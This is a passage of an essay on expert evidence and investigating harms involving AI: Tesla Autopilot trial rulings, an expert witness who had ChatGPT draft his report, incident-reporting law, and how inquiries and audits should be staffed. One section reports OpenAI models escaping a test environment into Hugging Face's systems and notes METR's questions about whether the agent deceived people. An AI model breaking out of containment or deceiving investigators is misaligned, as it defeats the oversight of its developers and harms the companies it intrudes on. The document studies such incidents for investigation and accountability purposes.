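Moore thought each lockout should have lasted a week, and that McGee would then have been without Autopilot at the junction or would have driven more carefully to avoid losing it. Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of the later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Bloom found Tesla's argument persuasive but left the question to the jury, because an expert does not have to be certain.

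I think the objection is weaker than Bloom allowed. If McGee had behaved as he did that day, the lockout earlier in the drive would have switched Autopilot off well before the junction, whatever had happened in previous weeks. If an earlier lockout had still been in effect, Autopilot would have been off from the start.

Moore also relied on what he called an "empirical study" of Tesla owners who faced week-long suspensions. It consisted of conversations with people he had not identified or recorded. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study, but she let him use the conversations as part of his experience. She noted that Tesla had since adopted week-long suspensions.

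On the question of unsuitable roads, Moore could cite Tesla's manual, where the company wrote that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, cyclists and no central divider. The car could use GPS to identify the type of road, and Tesla already blocked the feature in some situations, such as when a door was open. General Motors limited its system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that GM's system called for more precautions because drivers could take their hands off the wheel, and that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver. Bloom thought a jury could weigh those points.

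The missing warning was the simplest issue, because the log and video showed what the car had detected and that it had not reacted. Tesla argued that no car of that year would have stopped. Florida law let the plaintiffs use the consumer-expectation test, so Moore did not have to propose a better design. Tesla also said that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, but the two sides disagreed about which features this had switched off.

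#### Why one training opinion failed and the other passed

Moore said that Tesla had not trained its owners enough, and the plaintiffs pointed out that he had spoken to more than 50 owners who had received no training. But he did not say what Tesla should have taught them, what standard it had missed, or how more training would have made this crash less likely. Bloom excluded the opinion because only Moore's word supported it. Moore's opinion about beta software failed for a similar reason. He said that it "speaks for itself" and never explained what Tesla meant by "beta" or why beta software was more dangerous.

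Cummings reached much the same conclusion about training but gave her sources. Tesla's experts had confirmed that the company offered no formal instruction and that drivers learned mostly by trial and error. Other manufacturers had announced training for dealers by 2017. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car.

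Cummings's sources provide better support for the claim that training was limited than for the claim that limited training caused the crash. The survey found confusion in only 7% of drivers, and McGee testified that he knew the car did not drive itself and that watching for stop signs was his job. Cummings also admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. Bloom still let her say that poor training and warnings had contributed to the crash, because a jury could believe that McGee had accepted responsibility for the car while also expecting it to save him.

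#### Whether he would have crashed anyway

Tesla's main argument was that people drop phones in ordinary cars too. Moore accepted that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and Cummings called it "speculative" to say whether he would have been using his phone. Tesla asked Bloom to end the case on this ground, but she refused. She held that McGee and Tesla could both have caused the crash. The plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. Florida law requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, so the design claim would have failed if she had excluded both experts.

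Bloom was right that an expert needn't rule out every other possibility. But Moore's argument requires both that week-long lockouts would have taken Autopilot away from McGee and that he would then have watched the road. The log strongly supports the first claim. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because it counted his lapses only while Autopilot was on. He used Autopilot for at least 84% of his driving time, and nobody had measured his attention during the rest. Bloom relied on common sense for the second claim, reasoning that a driver who has to steer must look up more often.

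A stricter judge could have read the 2023 amendment differently. Bloom correctly stated that the plaintiffs had to prove their experts' reliability. But on two of Moore's opinions, she asked whether his methods were so unreliable that she should exclude them, which comes close to making Tesla prove that they were unreliable. In *St. John v. Toyota*, Selna refused to let Michael Barr say that a software fault caused the crash. Barr had no record of what the software did, whereas Moore had a record of the Tesla driver's behaviour on the drive, but the judges also differed in how large a gap between evidence and conclusion they would tolerate.

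#### Two experts on one question, and Tesla's tests

Tesla also argued that Moore and Cummings would repeat each other. Bloom disagreed, and compared them to a quarterback and a physicist who both explain the best way to throw a football. The quarterback knows from practice what works and the physicist can explain why, so if they agree, the jury has better evidence than either could give alone. Moore had worked mainly from the car's log, and Cummings from her knowledge of how people and automated systems fail together. Jurors might count experts instead of judging their reasons, so Bloom left Tesla free to object at trial if the testimony overlapped too much.

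Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. To be admitted as evidence, an experiment that re-creates an accident must be "substantially similar" to it. In Harrington's first set of tests, cars approached a target from behind, in daylight and at 25 miles per hour. Bloom excluded these because McGee had hit the side of a parked Tahoe at night at about 60. She admitted the other two sets, in which cars drove towards the side of a vehicle at night and at about the right speed. For the last set, Harrington had copied the road signs, the flashing light and the Tahoe's paint colour.

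The plaintiffs objected that Harrington had kept the cars' driver-assistance systems switched off during the tests. Bloom admitted the tests anyway, because the jury had to decide how much of Autopilot was working when McGee crashed. An engineer who reruns a chatbot should expect similar objections. If the user had talked to an older version for three months, testing today's version with a short question resembles Harrington's daylight tests.

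#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal is before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief of 9 July 2026 in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require car makers to adopt features that are not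 industry standard. Moore and Cummings both used other companies' restrictions on where their systems work as evidence against Tesla, so a ruling on that point could affect what future experts may argue.

### When a chatbot does the expert's analysis

Moore and Cummings at least formed their own opinions. In January 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, killed three people. Plaintiffs sued 3M, whose technician had serviced the factory's gas detectors, and 3M hired a mechanical engineer, Josh Autenrieth, to assess whether the work had met the proper standard. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that he charged $475 an hour and $90,000 in total. At that rate, the total would be about 189 hours' work.

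A plaintiffs' lawyer noticed that a document by Autenrieth, an expert witness, read like a chatbot's writing. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he had asked for an "exceptional expert witness report" showing that 3M was "0% at fault". ChatGPT returned a draft 17 minutes later, according to *AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026). The draft opened with a promise to evaluate the technician's work and concluded that 3M had "0% technical causative responsibility". Autenrieth had also asked "what am I looking at?" about photographs of gas detection equipment he had uploaded.

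3M tried to disqualify its own expert, so the plaintiffs called him to testify. Irish Legal News' *US* reports that he admitted ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his credentials. In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal.

Juries have disagreed about this explosion without seeing the chat logs, so the logs may not explain the verdict. Casady (2026) reported in *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* that in May another jury had blamed Watson Grinding alone.

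Autenrieth's credentials don't resolve the objection. An expert who asks for a conclusion before doing the analysis has not applied any method to the facts. The photograph question is worse, because it suggests that he relied on ChatGPT for the knowledge he was there to supply. Drug & Device Law Blog, written by lawyers for drug and device makers, compares such experts to witnesses who parrot another specialist. On that view, the main problem is that the opinion is no longer the expert's own, and invented citations are a symptom of that.

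The blog describes several rulings that fit this view. In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, a judge rejected a 172-page report that AI had produced within 72 hours. The expert had not read the sources it cited. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to calculate damages and could not remember what he had asked it. The judge ran the calculation on Copilot and got three different answers, none of which matched the expert's. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a specialist in AI and misinformation cited two articles that did not exist. The judge was particularly troubled that the specialist normally used software to check citations for academic journals but had not done so for the court, the sort of double standard that *Kumho* forbids.

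In *Ferlito*, the splitting maul case, Brown instead allowed the expert's testimony. Lehnert had finished his report before he asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to a handle, and he was "quite amazed" that its answer matched his. Brown saw little risk that this had impaired his judgment, since the opinion rested on decades of experience and on mauls already for sale with the metal pin that Lehnert recommended. That was reasonable, but ChatGPT's answer added almost no support for the opinion, because a common opinion will appear often in a model's training data whether or not it is correct.

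The blog goes too far in arguing that courts should exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate how the model works. An engineer investigating an AI incident will normally use AI to write code and search logs. The engineer can check the code by running it on cases with known answers, and the search by reading a sample of the records it left out. An engineer who does this and can defend each step without the chatbot is presenting their own analysis, just as they would be if they had used a calculator.

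The other side can't check any of that without seeing what the expert asked the AI. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group suing Shell to hand over the prompts used by its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes. According to Dechert, she had used GPT-4o to select relevant documents from Shell's files, and the judge considered this part of her method. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) described the order as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. In June the order was on hold while the court considered the group's objection.

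Swift expects experts to respond by leaving less evidence, for example by asking a model for five ways to frame a report and choosing the one that suits the client. If that happens, prompts will show less about what the expert wanted, but they will still show gaps in the expert's knowledge.

### Machine output with no expert

A party can also offer a machine's conclusion without calling anyone to explain it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the rule-makers' example of an AI diagnostic report stating that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Rule 702 covers only witnesses, so the committee on evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707. According to Law360, the new rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met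 Rule 702's requirements (a) to (d). Basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

In an AI case, a family might want to show the jury a model's output identifying which step in an agent's log went wrong. Under Rule 707, they would have to prove that the model does this reliably, which would be difficult given Shen and colleagues' results.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. Its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two public hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, because courts already apply the existing rules to sophisticated computer analysis. Others feared that it would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's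 *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would describe the rule's target more precisely.

A more basic complaint is that Rule 702's terms describe human experts. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one submission urged the committee to write standards for machines so that readers would not have to adapt those terms themselves. For example, a judge can ask a human expert what data an opinion rests on, but for a language model "data" could mean the log it was given or the trillions of words it was trained on, and only the developer can describe the training data.

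On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee was gathering more opinions and planned a small conference for the autumn. Until a rule exists, a party facing unexplained machine output can rely on the older requirement that a process must produce accurate results before a court accepts its output. The party can also call its own engineer to challenge the output.

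### Whether the rules keep out bad evidence

Supporters of these rules can cite evidence that judges have kept from juries. Bloom excluded two of Moore's opinions and Harrington's daylight tests, and Selna excluded testimony about the untested Toyota bug. The threat of exclusion probably also improves evidence that no judge rules on, because lawyers don't want to pay for an opinion they can't use.

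The legal scholars Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon compared US states in 2005 and found no sign that replacing the general acceptance test with the *Daubert* standard made a practical difference in injury cases. In 2000 Michael Risinger found that companies and other civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost never kept out the prosecution's experts. At least part of that difference may be due to money, since a challenge usually needs a good lawyer and a second expert.

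Credentials matter in court, as critics say, but they are not decisive. Lehnert had no degree, and Moore's opinion on training was rejected despite his certificates. Bloom rewarded explanations backed by sources. That is a better test than a CV, but a fluent expert can also explain a wrong opinion. *Daubert* invites judges to ask about error rates, yet nobody asked Moore or Cummings how often they had been right about what a driver would have done. Few state judges in the 2001 survey clearly understood the idea of error rates.

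The complaint that juries hear weak causal claims also has some merit. But nobody can rerun McGee's drive without Autopilot, and a judge who required such proof would stop almost anyone from suing over a system that makes people careless. Judges can reasonably be stricter with testimony about the machine than with testimony about the person using it. They can exclude an opinion about a chatbot's answer if the expert could have tested it by rerunning the model but did not. When the claim is about what a person would have done, the judge can limit the expert to what the expert knows. Bloom could have let Moore testify that week-long lockouts would have left McGee without Autopilot, and let the jurors decide from the log and McGee's own testimony whether he would then have watched the road.

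## Assembling and running an investigation or audit

Unlike a judge, who can only accept or exclude the experts the parties bring, whoever runs an inquiry can choose the experts, decide what each one sees, and keep them apart until each has written an opinion. The order of these steps matters because an expert who has already heard a colleague's answer can't give an independent one.

### The order of work

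1. Appoint a lead who has no stake in the outcome. The lead runs the inquiry but doesn't answer any of its technical questions.
2. Write one question for each link in the causal chain, with the alternative it assumes. Write down the standard of proof and what the finding is for.
3. Secure the records and log everyone who handles them.
4. Put a name beside every question, and test that person on that kind of question. If nobody suitable is available, leave the space blank and report the gap.
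5. Collect a written opinion from each expert before any of them meet. It should give a probability, the evidence for it, and what would change the expert's mind.
6. Hold a joint session on the points where opinions differ or depend on one another.
7. Record what the experts agree on, and let anyone who disagrees write the dissent in their own words.
8. State a probability and a level of confidence for each link, and then for the whole chain.

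The second and third steps overlap, since the lead should ask the provider on the first day to stop deleting records, even if the questions are still in draft.

One expert sometimes needs another's answer. The sepsis physician, for example, needs the engineer's estimate of how much sooner a properly working system would have raised an alert. The lead can keep the two opinions independent by asking the physician for separate probabilities for treatment given two, four and six hours earlier.

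In 2000 Timothy Hofer, Rodney Hayward and colleagues tested whether discussion makes reviewers more reliable. Pairs of physicians rated the care in hospital records, discussed it and rated it again. Discussion increased agreement within pairs, but not between pairs who had read the same records. An inquiry that starts with a meeting may therefore reach a consensus that another group of equally good experts would not. A joint session is still useful for finding plain mistakes, such as two experts assuming different treatment times. Investigators should record each expert's probability estimate before and after the session, with the reason for any change.

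Dissent belongs in the report because the dissenter may be right. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his account of the shuttle's reliability. The commission printed his account as an appendix. Feynman wrote that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole program, which was much closer to the engineers' estimate.

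The last step calls for two things because a probability doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. A probability of 0.7 based on a year of ward records deserves more trust than the same figure based on one nurse's memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to ask the provider for missing evidence and to record in the report any that isn't supplied.

#### Dividing up a real incident

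In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company reconstructed the agents' activity itself and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. Dividing the work by question makes sense, although OpenAI chose everyone involved. People who know how intruders move through a network may not know how training could have produced a model that behaves like an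 intruder.

METR published its own proposal for such inquiries on 28 July. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should ask which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower initial inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

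The METR and Redwood researchers needed AI to read so many records. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models and warned that this could weaken the investigation. A model might overlook the same things as the model under investigation, or excuse them. Investigators in this position can have people read a random sample of the records and have another developer's model reread the rest.

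### Who should lead

The team's leader could be a specialist in one field, such as a machine-learning engineer, or someone with interactional expertise in several. Someone with interactional expertise can follow what the engineer, the physician and the human-factors specialist are saying but couldn't do their work.

One reason to choose a lead who understands several fields is that many errors in an inquiry come from experts misunderstanding each other. For example, the engineer and the ward specialist may have different sepsis alerts in mind, and a lead who understands both fields can ask the question that exposes the mismatch. Deep specialists also tend to look for causes in their own field, as the FBI's analysts did when they blamed a sailor's personality for the explosion on the USS *Iowa*.

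The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is an encouraging example. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, was a retired admiral who had investigated the bombing of the USS *Cole* but had no background in spaceflight. NASA managers doubted that a piece of insulating foam could have done fatal damage to the wing. Gehman's board had engineers fire foam at a real wing panel, and it punched a large hole. The board also blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam for the accident, which a team of materials engineers might not have done.

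Gehman's success proves little, because it is only one case and he had many specialists around him. Nobody seems to have compared how inquiries turn out under different kinds of leaders.

There are good arguments against having a generalist lead the investigation. Collins spent about a decade becoming fluent in one field, so very few people can be fluent in machine learning, sepsis care and human factors at once. Many who seem fluent in all three have only read the papers. Fluency also goes out of date, and a lead who no longer talks to practitioners may not notice. When two engineers disagree, a generalist can't tell which one is right and may side with the better speaker. Some questions, such as whether the Camry's memory could overflow, tend to occur only to people who have worked in the field.

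The choice of lead investigator should depend on what is in doubt. If everyone accepts that a robot's arm killed a worker and the only dispute is why the arm moved, an engineer should lead. If the causal chain involves a machine, a hospital ward and a disease, a generalist is the better choice, with a deputy from the field where there is the most doubt. The lead should pass a blind written test in at least two of the fields involved. The lead should not be able to overrule experts on their own questions, only to report that others disagree.

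A checklist can make up for some of what a lead doesn't know. Ezell and colleagues describe one from aviation that sorts causes into four levels: the organisation, its supervision, the conditions that made an unsafe act likely, and the act itself. If no expert is working on one of these levels, the lead should ask why.

### When experts disagree

#### Experts chosen by the parties

In most US lawsuits, each side hires its own experts and questions the other's, so each has a strong reason to look for every weakness in the other's evidence. In the British Post Office case, for example, the subpostmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, searched Fujitsu's error records. But lawyers can pick experts with unusual views. Suppose most sepsis physicians would put a patient's chance of survival with earlier treatment at about 0.25, but a few would say 0.6. The family's lawyers need to find only one of those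 few, and the jury, seeing one physician on each side, may assume the profession is evenly split.

#### Experts chosen by the court

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a US judge appoint an expert who agrees to serve. Both sides may question that expert and may still call their own experts. In most civil cases, the judge decides how the two sides split the cost.

Judges seldom appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, surveyed federal judges for a 1993 study and found that only about one in five had ever done so. When judges did appoint an expert, the result went against the expert's advice in only 2 of 58 cases. The experts may have been right nearly every time, or the judges and juries may have felt unable to disagree with them. If they felt unable to disagree even some of the time, a single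 mistaken expert appointed by the court is likely to determine the outcome.

A panel reduces that danger. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the judge coordinating the federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to assess whether implants cause diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They were an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist, and each wrote the chapter of the report on their own field. In late 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show a link. The lawyers then questioned them on video, so that courts across the country could use the testimony without calling the scientists again.

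The Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion in 1999, which is some evidence that the panel got the science right. But the panel took two years and came late, after Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of the claims. Neutrality was also hard to secure. Plaintiffs' lawyers learned that the panel's rheumatologist had dealings with one of the manufacturers while serving, and Pointer refused to disqualify him.

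The panel was asked about general causation. That question arises in the same form in every lawsuit, which makes a panel worth its cost. The judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could use California's equivalent of Rule 706 to ask a panel whether long conversations with a chatbot can bring on psychosis. The answer would help in many of the lawsuits, but it couldn't settle whether ChatGPT made Mariah Hill ill.

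#### Joint statements and concurrent evidence

English civil courts often tell the parties' experts to meet without lawyers and write a statement of what they agree on, what they don't, and why. The parties don't have to accept what their experts agree on. In the Horizon trial, this process produced the admission that at least 12 bugs had left lasting errors in branch accounts, something years of prosecutions had failed to do.

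A joint statement by experts depends on the lawyers staying out of the drafting. In *BDW Trading v Integral Geotechnique* (2018), a dispute about contaminated land, the judge criticised an expert for sending a draft of the joint statement to her side's lawyers and adopting some of their suggestions. An inquiry's lead can avoid this by having the experts write and sign the statement before anyone else reads it.

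Australian courts pioneered concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts testify together, the judge takes them through the points in dispute, and they can question one another. If an engineer gives an evasive answer, another expert is there to notice and challenge it. A 2016 review for England's Civil Justice Council found that judges and experts who had tried the method mostly liked it, and thought it saved time and clarified the dispute.

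The legal scholar Gary Edmond has objected that judges' satisfaction with a procedure is poor evidence that it leads to correct findings. He is right, and the same objection applies to joint statements. Courts rarely learn the true answer, so nobody can say which method is most accurate. A confident speaker may also dominate the session. The lead can limit this by starting from the written opinions and hearing from junior members first.

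#### Matching the method to the question

If rerunning the system could settle a dispute, the experts should design a rerun instead of continuing to debate. In what Kahneman called "adversarial collaboration", people who disagree choose a test together, and each writes down in advance which result would count against them. For example, two engineers who disagree about whether an old dosing sheet caused a chatbot's answer can agree on the chatbot version, the replacement document and the number of runs, then count how often the answer changes.

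No rerun will show whether a dead patient would have lived, so the lead needs several independent opinions and should report the spread. The study of deaths in veterans' hospitals gives an idea of how many. Reliability for two reviewers was 0.34. A standard formula for *k* reviewers, where *r* is the reliability of one, is:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This makes *r* about 0.2, and it takes ten reviewers to reach 0.72. The formula assumes that the reviewers judge separately, so ten physicians who have discussed the case first may add little to the judgment of one. Most inquiries can't pay for ten reviewers, so they should first work out whether a disagreement matters.

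### Who may investigate

Neither the EU nor the United States appears to require a particular qualification to investigate AI accidents. Their laws mostly set out which company has to report an incident and to whom.

#### The EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has at most 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues list shorter limits of 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that an investigation and corrective measures follow the report.

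The provider carries out the first investigation itself. Article 73 doesn't require the provider's investigators to be independent or have any particular expertise. But they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) interpreted "malfunction" broadly to include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. The malfunction must have caused the harm, or be likely to have caused it, but the link can be indirect, for instance when a doctor relies on a system's mistaken analysis. This test is only for deciding whether to report, and the draft gives no numerical threshold for "likely". Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's template initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. A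 template from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, includes a question from the start about whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The Commission's approach is quicker, but the lead of a later inquiry should keep the company's first guess from the experts until they have written their opinions.

Much of this has little practical effect in late 2026. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months. One postponed duty, to assess effects on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably matter little until the rules defining those systems apply.

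Article 73 as adopted in 2024 would mostly not apply to a sepsis alert. For AI systems that are medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the supplier reports a death under the EU's medical device rules. Those rules require a report when a causal link is "reasonably possible", which is an even lower bar.

The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidance doesn't cover this duty. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but might not require reports of future incidents. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they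 affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The panel warns the AI Office about dangerous models, advises on how to evaluate them, and can help national authorities on request. The membership criteria suit the task of assessing an AI system's role in causing harm, but they don't require medical expertise, so an authority investigating a death from sepsis, for example, would have to find physicians elsewhere.

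#### The United States

No federal law sets up an investigator for AI accidents in general, though agencies such as NHTSA and the NTSB cover particular industries. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency-services office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out what counts as a critical safety incident, including the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Bowen Wan's death would probably not qualify under either law, because it involved a chatbot's bad advice about a drug rather than theft or loss of control.

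### How an audit differs

An auditor checks whether a company met stated criteria, which doesn't require knowing whether anyone was hurt. Suppose the supplier of the sepsis alert promised to test each new version on 1,000 past patients and to check every month for late alerts. The auditor needs people who understand the criteria, can tell a real test from a staged one, and know how to sample records. The auditor doesn't need a physician to estimate whether a particular patient would have lived. The audit needs a physician only if it also covers whether the criteria are good enough.

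Audits and investigations also need different records. If the supplier skipped a tenth of its required checks across many hospitals, an auditor who samples 29 of those checks at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was skipped, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. The same sample would be nearly useless to an investigator, who needs the records of one ward on one night.

An audit's result doesn't prove whether the system caused a particular harm. The supplier may have skipped its checks in a month when the alert worked, or done every check and still missed the fault that delayed this alert. An auditor who passed a system also shouldn't investigate it after an accident, because finding a fault would suggest that the audit had missed something.

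#### Standards for auditors

In July 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC 42006:2025. It applies to organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI systems. These certification bodies must define what their auditors need to know about AI and auditing, and make sure each team collectively has that knowledge. ISO/IEC 42006 is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. It is a sensible model for staffing an audit, but it doesn't cover who can judge the cause of an injury. A certificate shows that a company has a sound management system, not that a particular product is safe.

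Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to accredit outside auditors of AI agents. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Its engineers could test whether a wire overheated, but tests for AI agents are much less settled, so accreditation would have to start with narrow skills.

#### Whether evaluators need a licence

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's plan for independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a lab and its models. The lab could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of one of the catastrophes listed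 in the bill, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, which was one way it differed from what safety advocates wanted. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that, like Anthropic's, is not law.

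Under registration, the government knows who the evaluators are, but not whether they are competent. A licence could require them to pass a test. The government could also revoke the licence of anyone who was too lenient with a client, which matters most when the client is paying for the evaluation.

Licensing is difficult because it needs an agreed test of competence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. A broad licence issued now might mainly protect the firms already in the business. A licence for narrower work would be easier to defend, because an examiner can already test whether someone can find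 planted faults in a system's logs or rerun a model correctly, and could refuse a licence to people who can't.

#### How deep an audit goes

The word "audit" covers very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of particular systems within a fixed time, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Without such labels, readers might give a review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who called their own work "relatively lightweight", as much weight as months of testing.

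Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. Tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development and mainly involved an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The argument is sound for that kind of risk, though Apollo has an interest in making it because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. Someone who works inside a company for a year also develops some loyalty to it, so an embedded evaluator should supply facts to a later investigation but not decide its outcome.

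### The hospital inquiry

The inquiry into the late sepsis alert might have this staff:

| Task or question | Person | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the inquiry | A hospital-accident investigator who can follow both engineers and physicians | Blind written questions in both fields | None |
| Explain the alert's log | The supplier's engineer | An outsider checks a sample against patients' records | Facts only |
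| Would a sound system have alerted in time? | An independent engineer who runs clinical models | 20 seeded cases on a similar alert | 0.8 |
| Would staff have acted on it? | A human-factors specialist, with evidence from the ward's nurses | Simulator recordings with planted wrong alerts | 0.7 |
| Would the patient have lived? | Two physicians who treat sepsis, working separately | No answer key exists, so the lead compares their ratings of other files | 0.2 and 0.6 |

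The lead doesn't call an interpretability researcher, because the reruns reproduce the late alert and nobody disputes how the model calculated its score.

The two physicians disagree widely. In the joint session, they discover that they read the same blood test differently. One thinks it shows that the patient's organs were already failing when a properly working system would have issued an alert. The other thinks the laboratory mishandled the sample. Neither persuades the other, and they can't retest the sample because nobody kept it.

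The probability that the late alert caused the death is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11 with the first physician's figure and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34 with the second's. Both are below one half, so the finding is the same whichever physician is right. The alert and response links multiply to 0.56, so causation would be more likely than not only if the treatment figure exceeded 0.5/0.56, or about 0.89, which is well above both physicians' figures.

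The obvious next step would be to hire a third physician, and it would probably waste money. The lead should look at the other two links first. If the second physician is right, their combined probability would have to rise from 0.56 to more than 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Certainty about one of them wouldn't be enough:

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The alert link becomes certain | 1 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
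| The response link becomes certain | 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Both become much stronger | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.51 |

Both links are fairly easy to check. The engineer can run more tests on the saved version, and the human-factors specialist can look at how quickly the ward responded to earlier alerts for similar patients. If the combined figure rises above 0.83, the physicians' dispute starts to matter and it is worth paying for more physicians. Otherwise, the lead can stop. If the first physician is right, no evidence about the machine or the ward could raise the result above 0.2.

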